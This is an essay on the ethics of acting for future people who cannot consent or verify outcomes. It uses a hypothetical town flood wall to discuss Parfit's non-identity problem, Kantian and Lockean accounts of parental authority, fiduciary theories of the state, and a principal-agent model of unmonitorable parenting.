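# Acting for Future People Without a Mandate or a Way to Check the Results

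## Why is it hard to justify acting for people who cannot ask, agree or check?

Governments, families, courts and charities sometimes spend money or effort on people who will live long after the spending ends. Philosophers, lawyers and political theorists have asked what justifies this, mostly in separate literatures on parents and children, on trustees and managers, and on what one generation owes to later ones. The difficulty in all of them is that the people meant to benefit never asked for the work, cannot agree to it, and will often be born too late for anyone now alive to learn whether it helped.

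Suppose a town council spends 1 million this year on a flood wall that will help nobody now living but will prevent 20 million of damage in 100 years. The council is the agent, the body that acts for others. The residents of 2126 are the beneficiaries, and today's taxpayers are the payers. Even if the engineers' estimates are correct, it is unclear what, if anything, gives the council a warrant, meaning a sufficient moral basis, of whatever kind, for acting for someone else.

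### What a mandate and a check normally do

The most familiar warrant for acting on someone's behalf is a mandate, an explicit instruction from that person or from somebody entitled to give it. When a homeowner hires a builder to put up a garden wall, her instruction permits work that would otherwise be trespass. It also tells the builder what she wants, which might be low brick rather than a high fence, and commits her to paying for it. Because she gave the instruction, she can withdraw it, so a builder who starts digging in the wrong place can lose the job.

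The residents of 2126 supply none of this for the flood wall. They have not given the council permission or offered to pay. They might prefer a restored marsh, or they might have moved the town uphill. The councillors will be dead before any of these residents could dismiss them. Iñigo González-Ricoy, a political philosopher in Barcelona, argues in *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that citizens can treat a parliament's acts as their own because they authorise its members and hold them to account, and that future people can do neither. He adds that future people's interests are hard to know and will probably conflict, both between and within generations.

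A verifier is a person or body able to establish whether the work was done and whether it did good. The homeowner is her own verifier because she can walk out and look. A builder who expects her to look has a reason to dig proper foundations. Her inspection also helps correct mistakes, which matters because even a perfectly honest builder can misread plans.

About half of this checking is possible for the flood wall. Next year an engineer can measure its height and test the concrete. But nobody alive can find out whether the height was right, whether the flood came, or whether 20 million was close to the true figure. If the council has misjudged the river by a metre, the mistake will remain for a century. The political philosopher Santos Campos points out in *Intergenerational justice* that the present gets no information from the future. He grants that some needs, such as access to basic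 goods, are easy to predict, but what later people will think of present decisions is unknown.

González-Ricoy's Blog of the APA essay relays the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that people who speak for future generations may also use the position to push their own agenda, since those generations cannot contradict them. For example, a councillor whose brother sells cement could dishonestly claim that future residents want a wall. Economists and lawyers call a milder form of this problem unverifiable work, meaning work whose quality nobody can prove to a third party such as a court, even if people close to it can see it. The wall is a harder case because even the people closest to it cannot see its benefit.

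### Permission from whom?

The council needs two permissions, one to rearrange the beneficiaries' riverfront and claim to be acting for them, and another to take 1 million from people who will get nothing for it.

If every living resident voted for the wall, that would go a long way towards justifying the cost to the people who pay for it, but it would not show that the living are entitled to arrange the lives of people a century away. If people in 2126 could somehow ask for the wall, acting on their behalf would be much easier to justify, but a pensioner today could still ask why she has to pay. The council cannot tell her that she is making an exchange because, as *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen) points out, living people can do something for future people but can expect nothing in return.

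Some philosophers would say that the beneficiaries have no permission to withhold. Under the Will Theory of rights, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, a person has a right against someone only if she can exercise it over that person's conduct. People who will live a century from now never have that power over the present council, so on this theory they hold no rights against it. The rival Interest Theory requires only that a right protect some interest of its holder, who need not be able to demand or waive anything. Future people will have rights when they exist, and present acts can harm the interests those rights protect. The Interest Theory seems the better guide here, since a resident who drowned because the council put the wall in the wrong place would have a complaint, whether or not she could have made it in advance.

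Acting without someone's consent is not always wrong. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness at the cost of a facial scar. Parfit thinks the surgeon deserves no blame, since he overrides nobody's autonomy and knows that the operation will not be worse for the patient. The council's position is different, because the surgeon has a particular patient who will wake up next week, see the scar and be able to complain.

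### Leaving, binding and speaking

How much authority the council needs over the beneficiaries depends on what it does to them. It can benefit a resident of 2126 by building the wall and letting her do as she likes with it. It can bind her, for example by adding a permanent ban on building along the bank, or by borrowing the million on terms that leave her generation to repay it. Or it can speak in her name, as when a councillor tells a planning hearing that future residents demand the wall.

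Leaving her a benefit seems to need the least authority. If the wall turns out to be useless, she can ignore it or knock it down, and the council has made no claim about what she wants. Binding her removes options she would otherwise have had. Speaking in her name may not remove any options, but it attributes to her a decision she never made, and other people then act on it.

Few benefits come without drawbacks. The wall will block a view and need repairs, and people will build houses that depend on it, which will make it expensive to remove. A gift can also harm the person who receives it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, imagines someone hit on the head by a gold bar dropped from the sky as a present. He is richer on balance, but he has still been harmed. The difference between leaving future people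 something and binding them is therefore a matter of degree, and a rough test is how easily they could undo what they received. Whether present decisions amount to ruling future people is a separate dispute. None of this reduces what the council owes the people paying for the wall, because the pensioner pays the same amount whether it is a gift or an imposition.

### Which future people?

The term "future people" covers cases that need separate treatment. Like people not yet born, a five-year-old in the town cannot meaningfully agree to the wall, but she exists, someone can find out what she is like, and in fifteen years she can say what she thinks. In the example, the wall does not benefit her, though she may well have to help pay for its repairs.

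Other people do not exist yet but will exist whatever the council does. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Had he buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through unharmed. Parfit argues that he has harmed this child, and that her not having existed when he left the glass is no excuse. He compares this to shooting an arrow into a distant wood where there might be someone. An archer who hits someone is grossly negligent, even though he cannot identify that person. If we can harm people who will live a century from now, it is hard to see why a town could not help them.

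The difficulty starts with people whose existence depends on the act itself. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit claims that, on every plausible view of personal identity, anyone not conceived within a month of the time when they were in fact conceived would never have existed. Very small events can change when people conceive. Parfit remarks that television closing down an hour early during the British miners' strike of 1974 affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million births.

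A flood wall brings in building crews, raises a tax and changes who buys houses by the river, and so affects who is born. Parfit thought that one or two centuries after a choice between community-wide policies, everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born under the other policy. A single town's wall may have this effect more slowly, but by 2126 many of the people living behind it will probably owe their existence to it. Parfit allows that when nobody can predict how a choice will affect who is born, one may usually reason as if the same people would live either way. That is a sensible working rule, but it does not address the view that identity matters.

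### The non-identity problem

In Depletion, Parfit's best-known case, a community must choose between using up certain resources and conserving them. If it uses them up, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under conservation, then much lower for many centuries, though the later lives will still be worth living.

Depletion can greatly lower the quality of life for centuries and yet be worse for nobody who ever lives. Had the community conserved, couples would have met and conceived differently, and a person born three centuries later would not have existed. Her life is worth living, so depletion did not leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The same holds for everyone else then alive. If causing someone to exist can benefit her, depletion has even benefited her. This is the non-identity problem. It undercuts the natural objection that depletion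 is worse for the people who come later, and it is hard to avoid because many people also accept the person-affecting intuition that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

The reasoning undermines claims of help as well as claims of harm, and the claims of help are the ones that matter for the wall. A woman who exists in 2126 only because the council built the wall is not better off than she would have been without it, because without it she would not have existed. The council says it acted for her sake, but it seems to have done nothing for her.

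A few philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin holds that choices like depletion are not wrong, and seem wrong only because people confuse them with ordinary cases, where a low quality of life is a sign that someone has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the fair objection that readers of Parfit have the distinction clearly in mind and still think depletion is wrong.

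Parfit's own test compares two medical programmes, only one of which the state can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treat it. In the second, they test women before conception for another condition that causes the same handicap, and advise those who have it to wait two months, until it disappears. With either programme, 1,000 children a year are born without the handicap. Cancelling the pregnancy programme is worse for particular children, who would have been cured, whereas cancelling the other is worse for no one, because waiting would have produced different children. Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile and calls this the No-Difference View. He reports that more people he knows agree than disagree, which is weak evidence, but he also argues that the handicapped children in one outcome would be no worse off than the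 different handicapped children in the other.

### What the replies leave of acting for someone

Parfit answers with an impersonal principle. If two choices would lead to populations of equal size, the worse outcome is the one in which people's lives go less well, whoever those people are. The comparison works even if nobody would exist in both populations. The principle is hard to extend to populations of different sizes. Adding up total wellbeing implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit found repugnant. Averaging wellbeing implies that a very happy child should not be born if everyone else is happier still. Parfit called the wider principle Theory X, but he did not find it.

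Under the impersonal reply, the council still has a reason to build the wall, because it is better if the town is dry in 2126, whoever lives there. But in a note to the energy paper, Parfit says that his conclusion covers only general duties to benefit and not to harm. He lists promising, friendship and, for politicians, representation as relations that hold only between particular people. A council that relies on impersonal value can therefore say that it is making the future better. It cannot use the same argument to say that it represents anyone, and it has no client to be loyal to.

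Other philosophers still focus on harm to individuals but change the definition of harm. Ordinarily, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the threshold account, an act harms someone only if it brings her into existence below some decent level of wellbeing or, if she already exists, causes or allows her to be below it. It must also be true that she would not be in that state if the agent had had nothing to do with her, and that the agent, if unable to avoid such harm, failed to minimise it. On this account, resource depletion that leaves later people unable to meet their basic needs harms them, even though they would not have existed without it.

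One objection comes from a man who wrote to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit takes him to be waiving any right his mother might have violated. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) reply that endorsing an act afterwards is not consenting to it, and shows at most that the person is better off existing.

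A more damaging limit is how little the threshold covers. In one version of Depletion, the later people are much better off than people are now, though less so than they might have been, and no plausible threshold would count them as harmed. Nor would it count a rich man as harmed when a thief takes a convertible from his garage, so some defenders count an act as harmful if it meets either the threshold test or the ordinary one. If either test is enough, cancelling the pregnancy programme plausibly becomes the worse choice, because it is harmful on both tests while cancelling the other programme is harmful on only one. The No-Difference View is then hard to keep. In the wall case, the threshold account does give a real person a claim against the council, but chiefly a claim not to end up below the threshold. If 2126 is prosperous and the flood would ruin only carpets and cars, the account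 offers little support for saying that the council owed her a wall.

The remaining reply is that we owe duties to whoever comes to fill a role. In Caspar Hare's version, what sometimes matters is what would have happened to the person who would have been in your place, even if that person never exists. Corey Katz describes a related move within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that moral principles must be justifiable to others. Here "others" means types of people, such as children, students or strangers, so it does not matter which individuals turn up. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, uses Scanlon's theory to argue that a risky policy can wrong those who live later. By analogy, Kumar thinks a reckless driver who endangers you and your child wrongs you both, even if the car happens to miss and nothing bad happens. If the same is true of policies, part of what the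 council owes the residents of 2126 is to decide carefully, and people can examine today whether it does.

Parfit doubted that a shared description could support the role reply. A general whose side always wins shows military skill, but not if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Likewise, a council can make "the town's residents" better off by improving particular people's lives or by changing who the residents are, and the familiar reason to help someone applies only to the first. This doubt seems right about benefit but weaker about duty, since a harbour master can owe care to whatever ships come in without knowing which they will be. The role reply therefore preserves the most of ordinary acting-for, because it gives the council an addressee and even something like an office held on her behalf. But the addressee is a description, which gives the council needs to estimate but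 no wishes to consult.

### A good reason is not yet an authorisation

Suppose one of these replies succeeds and there is a strong reason to build the wall. An engineer from the next town who has read Parfit and checked the river might have that reason. If he takes 1 million from the town's account and builds the wall, he has acted on a good reason but without authority. A council that votes by the proper procedure for a gilded fountain has the authority to build it but no good reason to.

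Santos Campos complains that writers on duties to the future have focused on justice and neglected legitimacy, a body's moral standing to make decisions that bind others. Democracies get much of their legitimacy from consent and participation, but future people can neither consent nor participate. The neglect matters because the non-identity debate is about what we have reason to do and how strong those reasons are. Their strength is itself unsettled. Floris (2026) asks whether duties to distant future people are as stringent as duties among contemporaries, as he says others often assume. An answer would help the council decide whether the wall is worth 1 million, but the council would still have to show that it may collect the money from the pensioner and that it may tell the planning hearing whom the wall is for.

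## What gives parents authority over a child who never agreed to it?

The council has no permission from the residents of 2126. Parents have none from their children either, yet hardly anyone thinks a mother needs a mandate to choose her daughter's food, school or doctor. Her authority includes a right to make these choices and a right to keep other people from making them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* gives the example of medical decisions that parents may make without state interference. Even a wiser neighbour may not enrol the girl in a better school. A justification of parental authority therefore has to explain why anyone may decide for the child, and why that person should be the parent.

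### Authority that comes from a duty

Kant, in *The Science of Right*, treats the missing consent as the source of the parents' duty. Parents freely choose to bring a person into the world without her consent. Because she is a person, they may not destroy her or leave her to chance as if she were something they had made. They owe it to her to make her as content as they can with the condition they have put her in. A child therefore has a right, without anyone having to sign or declare anything, to her parents' care from birth until she can support herself.

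The parents' authority follows from this duty. They have to raise a child who cannot yet manage her own body or mind, so they have a right to manage and train her. Kant thinks this right is unusual because parents do not own the child and cannot transfer the right to someone else, yet they may fetch her back from anyone who takes her in, much as an owner could recover a thing. Once she can support herself, their authority ends without their having to release her. She owes them nothing for her upbringing except gratitude, which they cannot enforce.

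Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, reads the duty as the parents' attempt to make up for the guilt of having created, on their own initiative, a person with a need for happiness. On this reading, parents are more like people who have caused an accident than like benefactors, which would explain why the child owes them no repayment.

The argument also avoids the non-identity problem, because Kant never claims that the child would have been better off if her parents had acted differently. In his view, they have obligations to her because their choice brought her into existence, which is the same fact that seemed to cancel the claims of future people. But the argument gives her a claim only against whoever created her.

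John Locke based parents' authority more on their duty to look after a child than on having created the child. *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), argues against writers who derived the power of kings from the power of fathers. It first points out that mothers have an equal title, which weakens the case for basing one man's rule on fatherhood. Locke then argues that children are born without reason and cannot be free to direct themselves by a law they are not yet able to know. Until a child can know it, "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Parents' duty, and so their power, lasts for this period. Locke thought the duty came from God, who made children and to whom parents must answer.

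In *Of Parental Power*, the second half of the chapter, Locke accepts that if the power exists only for the sake of the care, it should belong to whoever provides the care. A father who stops looking after his children loses his power over them, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child gains as much as a natural father has. A father may also entrust his son's education to someone else, for instance by apprenticing him. If a father dies without naming a guardian, the law appoints one. He may never dispose of the child's life, or of property the child has earned or received from others. His power ends when the child reaches the age of reason, which English law then put at 21. Grown children owe their parents honour for life, but this does not give the parents a right to command them.

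An adoptive mother is a hard case for Kant. She did not bring the child into the world, so his argument gives her no duty and therefore no authority. He also rules out a transfer of the birth parents' right. Locke can give her authority, as he does a foster-father. He also holds, sensibly, that a father who wants nothing to do with his child loses his power but keeps his duty. David Archard, a contemporary philosopher, makes a similar point about an estranged and abusive parent, who may have to pay for a child's support while having no say in how she lives. Owing something to a person is therefore not enough to entitle anyone to decide for her. The council might owe the residents of 2126 a great deal and still lack authority to arrange their riverfront.

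### Causing, accepting and working

Many later philosophers also hold that parental duty comes before parental authority, a view Jeffrey Blustein calls the priority thesis, but they disagree about how a particular adult acquires the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) sets out the main answers.

On the causal account, whoever causes a child to exist owes her care, even if, like an unwilling father, they did not mean to have her. But it is hard to define what counts as a cause. If it is enough that the child would not have existed otherwise, then the friend who introduced the couple is a parent, and so are the grandparents who urged them to have a baby. A definition narrow enough to exclude these people may seem designed just to give the right answer. It is also unclear how much someone owes a child for causing her to exist. Someone who has put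 a child in a needy position may have to see her safely to adulthood, but Elizabeth Brake argues that this obligation is smaller than the full responsibilities of a parent.

Brake defends a voluntarist account, on which people become parents by accepting the role. Parental duties are heavy and vary between societies, so she thinks it would be unfair to impose them on people who never accepted them. A related view is that intentions make someone a parent. In a case used to support it, Bruce stores sperm before risky medical treatment, a clinic confuses it with a donor's, and a stranger has his child. Many people doubt that Bruce has become a father in any sense that matters morally. But an unwilling father who chose to have sex has not accepted the role either, and many people think he owes his child something. People can also be parents before they intend to be. If a couple plan to give up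 their baby and change their minds 15 minutes after the birth, they were surely her parents during those 15 minutes.

In *How Do We Acquire Parental Rights?*, Millum (2010) argues that people earn parental rights by doing the work of a parent. His general principle is that, other things being equal, a person's stake in something is proportional to the appropriate work she has put into it, as when someone writes a song. People who have raised a child therefore have a right to continue and to exclude others. On this view, an adoptive mother who has raised a child is as much a parent as anyone, genes alone give no parental rights, and a child can have more than two parents.

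Millum measures work by effort rather than results, and weights the effort by how effective the chosen means were compared with the most effective means the person could have used. Ten hours spent on methods half as good as the best available to her would count for about five. Effort that fails through bad luck still counts, but effort that she could have known would achieve nothing does not. This measure is useful for anyone whose results will arrive after her death, because other people can assess her work without waiting for them.

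Millum's account does not make children property, because the rights that work produces depend on what is being worked on. Writing a song, breeding a kitten and raising a daughter therefore produce different rights. A child's welfare can also outweigh her parents' right, as when a court removes her from their care for neglect. But Millum denies that her welfare can create the right. She has a claim to a certain standard of care, but many adults could meet that standard, so her welfare cannot determine which of them has the right.

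Millum's theory does not explain what makes it permissible to start parenting a child. Millum counts only morally permissible work, so a kidnapper who raises a child well for five years has presumably earned no right to keep the child. Some other reason must therefore allow a person to take in a child before that person can begin to earn parental rights. Similarly, a council that has maintained a flood wall for 30 years may have a claim to go on managing it, but it could not have relied on that claim when it started building the wall.

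### Whose interests does the authority serve?

Some philosophers deny that parents deserve authority at all. Anca Gheaus and others defend the strongest child-centred view, that a child's parents should be whichever willing and competent adults would be best for her. Older children would mostly stay where they are, because separation would hurt them. But a newborn has formed fewer attachments, so it is hard to explain on this view why her birth parents should keep her if another willing and competent couple would raise her better.

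Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift reply that parents have interests too. They argue that caring for a child and receiving her spontaneous trust and affection is a good that no other activity offers, and that parental rights protect it. They use this good to decide what parents may do for their own children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think parental rights cover bedtime stories but not private schools or inheritances. Bedtime stories are covered, even though they give some children an advantage, because they are part of the intimacy that makes the relationship valuable.

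Gheaus objects that Brighouse and Swift's argument shows only why an adult should have some child to raise, not why they should raise a particular one. If a hospital reassigned every newborn to the best available home, the adults who received one would still get trust, affection and bedtime stories. The argument also supports the adoptive mother, because the relationship she wants does not depend on birth. It may well explain part of what people value in families, but it does not apply to an agent whose beneficiaries will never meet him.

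### Gold from the air

So far we have considered the duty that parents have because they created a child. Seana Shiffrin, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), asks whether it was all right to create her. In Shiffrin's example of gold falling from the sky, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortable, and he cannot visit or contact them to ask whether they want it. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth millions of dollars each, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold, but he is not sure he would have agreed if asked first.

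A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's leg while saving his life also injures him without his consent, but nobody blames her. Shiffrin explains the difference by saying that the rescuer prevented a greater harm, while the rich man only conferred a pure benefit, meaning a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. The size of the gain doesn't explain it, since the gold is worth far more than an arm costs to mend. Shiffrin thinks preventing greater harm can excuse an injury inflicted without consent, but a pure benefit cannot, even when we are certain the victim will think it well worth the injury.

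Parents are in the same position as the rich man. Creating a child doesn't rescue her from any harm, because she didn't exist before, yet every life includes pain, illness and death. Joel Feinberg had compared creation to rescue, on the grounds that both involve some evil that is unavoidable in bringing about a greater good. Shiffrin rejects the comparison and concludes that procreation is more morally problematic than people usually think, though not always wrong.

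The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that life is not an ordinary benefit, pure or otherwise. The injured islander can compare his life with the gold to his life without it, but a child has no such comparison to make. This weakens the analogy but does not obviously help the parents, who may then have caused the pain without providing any benefit to offset it.

A more familiar objection is that if a pure benefit can never justify a harm that someone didn't consent to, and every life involves harm, then nobody should ever have children. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, accepts this conclusion and thinks Shiffrin's case against procreation is as good as that of David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist. Most readers will be more confident that it is permissible for some people to have children than that the principle has no exceptions, so they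 have reason to weaken the principle.

Ordinary upbringing gives another reason. Suppose a mother teaches her son to ski and he breaks his arm. He gave no valid consent, and skiing is a pure benefit if anything is, but few people would say she wronged him if she took reasonable care. Shiffrin could answer that a childhood without risk would itself be harmful. That may be true, but if missing out on skiing can count as a harm, missing out on gold might too. A better explanation is that the mother may put him at risk in ways that a stranger dropping gold from an aeroplane may not, because she is responsible for his life as a whole and will be there to take him to hospital.

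Even in a weaker form, Shiffrin's distinction matters for the council. A flood wall that might injure somebody in 2126 at least protects people from a worse injury. A bandstand with the same risk would be much harder to defend, even if it gave future residents great enjoyment.

Other writers argue for limits on procreation without claiming that existence harms the child. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) find that births rarely meet Feinberg's strict conditions for such a harm, and propose a principle of parental responsibility instead. Laura Purdy's version would forbid people to have children unless they can ensure a decent life, including clean water, nutritious food and education, which seems to imply that many or even most of the world's children should not have been born. *Wrongful Life* contains an argument from rights that if people knowingly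 create a child who will be unable to enjoy something she has a right to, they violate that right.

### The right to an open future

Parental authority, whatever its source, does not cover everything a parent might choose. Feinberg (1980) proposed a limit while discussing parents with religious objections to schooling. He argued that a child has some rights she cannot use until she is an adult, but that other people can violate before then. A father who takes his daughter out of school at ten has closed off a career in medicine before she is old enough to want one. She may be happy on the farm, but she will have grounds for complaint as an adult. Feinberg says the father has violated her "right to an open future."

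The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the right can also support positive claims, for example to an education that leaves a child with a wide range of valuable lives to choose from. This version is harder to apply because every upbringing closes some options. Time spent on the violin can't be spent on tennis, and a parent who tried to keep every option open would never let the child get good at anything. The right seems more defensible as a ban on closing large parts of a life without a strong reason. Philosophers disagree about how strict the ban should be. Matthew Clayton, who asks what a grown child could approve of in retrospect, thinks parents should not even raise her in their own religion.

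The idea transfers quite well to people who are not yet born, because it already protects a future person. It gives the council a reason to avoid choices that would take the decision away from the residents of 2126, such as selling the riverbank permanently, even if the council doesn't know whether they will prefer a wall or a marsh. But building the wall would keep some choices open and close others. It would protect the town from flooding, which would leave residents few options, but it would also destroy the marsh, perhaps permanently.

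### What carries over to distant people?

The causal account of parenthood has to require more than affecting who is born. Otherwise the council would count as a parent of the residents of 2126, who will exist partly because of what people do now, and so would the local brewery, whose summer festival has probably led some couples to start families. Kant's argument applies only to people who freely bring someone into the world, and the councillors are not trying to create anybody. The argument in *Wrongful Life* is just as hard to use against them, because it concerns someone who acts to bring a child into existence while knowing what the child will lack.

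Parents' duties to their own children might indirectly extend to people living in 2126. If a mother owes her daughter a life the daughter can be content with, that may depend on how the daughter's own children will fare, and three or four such steps reach 2126. Elizabeth Cripps has asked whether parents have a special duty to act on climate change for this sort of reason. The duty seems to weaken at each step, since every generation of parents makes its own decisions. It would also fall only on parents, so it wouldn't explain why a council should tax people without children.

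Kant's remark about slavery may be more useful. He writes that a slave would have a duty to educate his children, but slavery has made him unable to, so the duty passes to the person who holds him as a slave. The slaveholder did not create the child, but acquires a parent's duty by preventing the parent from fulfilling it. By analogy, if the town's drainage works are making the river more dangerous, the council is making it harder for parents in 2126 to protect their children and has taken on part of those parents' duty. Kant does not apply the point to later generations, and it would cover only dangers that the living have helped to cause, not a flood that was coming anyway.

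The argument from dependence applies only in part to future people. The residents of 2126 depend on the council because nobody else can build a wall before they arrive. But in Locke's account, parents may choose for a child because she lacks reason, and these residents will not lack it. Most of them will be adults who understand their river better than today's engineers do. The council cannot consult them, so it has reason to take care over anything it does to them, but this doesn't suggest that it knows better than they will what is good for them.

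Someone has to decide for a baby now, because she would die if everyone waited until she could speak for herself. This is why a foster-father may pick up an abandoned child without asking permission. Some decisions about the future are similar. If the river will cut a new channel within ten years, doing nothing also determines where the town will be in 2126, so the people alive now have to choose. Many other decisions, such as the colour of the railings, can wait. A council that relies on the parental argument should be able to show that waiting would settle the matter before the people affected could decide it. Urgency alone also doesn't establish which living person should act. The law of guardianship covers an abandoned child, but there may be no equivalent for the residents of 2126.

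Parental authority is also easier to accept because it ends. Locke compares it to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. Until then, a mother can adjust to her daughter's objections, which begin at about two and are well argued by fifteen, and teachers and courts can step in. Authority over people in the distant future has no such period of growing up. Nobody can command the residents of 2126 before they exist, and the parental argument no longer supports commanding them once they are adults, which leaves only the authority to prepare things for them.

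Locke makes a similar distinction between generations. A father cannot bind his descendants to a government, because they are by nature as free as he was. He can leave them land on condition that they accept the government it is under, but they can refuse the land. A council could similarly leave money that a later council may spend only on the wall. Conditions on the riverbank itself are harder to refuse, because someone who grows up behind the wall would have to give up her town.

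### The state in the parent's place

Locke would have objected to any argument that infers a council's authority from a parent's. He thought parental and political power "perfectly distinct and separate", with different foundations and purposes. He argued that if they were the same, the prince would hold all parental power and his subjects would have none over their own children, which they plainly do have. Where fathers had become rulers, he attributed their rule to the consent of their grown children, even if that consent was tacit and hard to avoid.

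The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent defends a different connection in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011). He treats the state, like a parent or a trustee, as a fiduciary, an agent with discretion over another's interests who owes that person loyalty and care. He draws on Kant's account of the family, in which a child comes under her parents' power without agreeing to it and they may hold that power only on her behalf. Most people come under the power of a state without agreeing to it either. The state makes and enforces law, which no private person is entitled to do, and everyone subject to it is vulnerable to how it uses that power. Fox-Decent argues that the state's authority rests on this relationship, not on consent, and lasts only while the state exercises its powers for the people subject to them. A state that treats some of them as mere instruments exceeds what the relationship permits.

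This version withstands most of Locke's objection because Fox-Decent does not claim that rulers inherited their power from fathers, and he does not have to regard citizens as children. Even competent adults need a common legal order, and none of them may impose one on the rest. This model suits distant people better than the parental one because it can explain how an agent might owe loyalty to people whose judgement is as good as its own.

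It is less clear that the relationship already exists with people who do not yet exist. The council's by-laws bind the pensioner today, but they will bind a resident of 2126 only if later councils keep them, and by then she will have a council of her own. The power people have over her today is mostly physical and financial, through walls, pollution and debt. Fox-Decent's argument was made for a state and the people under its laws, but it could be extended to say that whoever holds such power over people must hold it on their behalf. One reason to extend it is that the town may still be the same legal body in a hundred years, so the residents of 2126 would have somebody to complain to, unlike children whose parents have died.

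The harder problem is that a state has many beneficiaries. A trustee with a single client can put her first, but Fox-Decent accepts that a public fiduciary cannot, so he interprets its duty as fairness and reasonableness among people with conflicting interests. If the residents of 2126 count among those people, so does the pensioner, and the council owes her loyalty for the same reason it owes them loyalty. It cannot justify taking her money just by saying that it is acting as the future residents' parent.

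## What keeps parents' work honest when nobody can check it?

Parents have wide authority over their children, and other people rarely check how they use it. A mother who reads to her son every night may be giving him a lifelong love of books, a slightly better vocabulary at seven, or nothing that lasts. By the time anyone could tell, he will be forty, and his life will also reflect his genes, his teachers and a lot of luck. He is a poor judge of her parenting while he is young, because small children tend to prefer the parent who is less strict about things like bedtime.

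People close to a family can see much of a parent's work, even though they couldn't prove it to a judge. A grandmother notices whether the mother listens to her son, and a teacher can guess after two meetings which fathers care how their daughters are getting on. A court can establish cruder facts, such as whether a child attended school or whether a broken rib matches the father's account of a fall. Since courts can enforce only what somebody can prove, they cannot enforce most of what makes someone a good parent.

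### Why a reward for results does so little

Suppose the state wants to pay a mother for how well her child turns out. Economists would call the state the principal and the mother its agent. Each unit of her effort, e, adds one unit to the child's measured result. Luck, genes and other people also affect the result, and v is the variance they add. The burden of her effort is ce²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before, and a higher c makes every unit harder.

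The state pays her a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the measured result. She works until the burden of another unit of effort equals the pay it brings, which happens when e = b/c. A higher b makes her work harder, but it also makes her income depend more on luck. If r measures her dislike of risk, bearing this risk is equivalent to losing rb²v/2, and the state has to raise the fixed sum by that amount or she will refuse the arrangement. The total gain to both sides is b/c − b²/2c − rb²v/2, which is greatest when b = 1/(1 + rcv).

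With r and c both equal to 1, the best reward is 0.5 per unit when v = 1 and 0.1 when v = 9. Her effort falls by the same amount, although the ideal effort is 1 in both cases. The state could offer a larger reward, but that would mostly expose her to the luck of her child's genes.

Now suppose she cares about the child and puts a weight a on his good, where 1 would mean that she values it as much as her own. With no reward, her effort is a/c. The variance doesn't affect this effort, because she cares whether or not anyone measures the results. If a is 0.5, her effort is 0.5 however noisy the results are. At v = 9, that is five times the effort that the best reward would get from an indifferent parent. If we count only the risk in her pay, the best reward to add would be 0.05, which would raise her effort to just 0.55.

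The model simplifies by assuming that pay rises in a straight line with results, that luck is normally distributed and adds to effort, and that the mother's dislike of risk does not depend on her wealth. It also assumes that someone can prove the result in time to pay her, but a bonus based on her son's salary at forty might not reach her until she is seventy. Finally, it includes only one kind of effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a job has several parts, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. For example, a mother paid according to her son's spelling test scores would spend more time drilling spelling and less on things that aren't tested.

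Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes rewards look worse, but the motive has a weakness too, because the weight a applies to what the parent believes is good for the child. For example, a father who loves his son and thinks boys need beating will put a lot of effort into beating him.

### Bonding and monitoring

The law already has rules for agents whom the beneficiary cannot control, such as trustees and company directors. In *Parents as Fiduciaries*, the American law professors Scott and Scott (1995) ask how far the same thinking explains family law. They borrow the distinction between monitoring and bonding from the economics of the firm. Monitoring means watching an agent to catch selfish conduct, as a court does when it reviews a guardian's accounts. Bonding means tying the agent's interests to the beneficiary's so that the agent restrains herself. The stronger the bonds, the less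 monitoring she needs. For example, people often appoint a relative as trustee, partly because a relative who cheats will have to face the family.

Even without the law, parents have strong motives to care for their children. Most love their children, see being a parent as a large part of who they are, and would be ashamed if their neighbours thought them neglectful. Scott and Scott add a biological motive, which they admit is more controversial, and cite research that found much less violence towards biological children than towards stepchildren. But monitoring a family would intrude on a relationship that needs privacy, and might discourage the parents, whose enthusiasm is a large part of what the child gets from them.

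Scott and Scott work out which rules would suit this situation by imagining the state and future parents bargaining over terms. The state wants children to grow into healthy adults, and parents want the satisfactions of raising them. The two sides would not agree to the rule for trustees, who may not buy or sell trust property on their own account even at a fair price. Under a rule that strict, a mother offered a promotion across the country might have to show that moving was best for her son, even though nobody would know whether it was.

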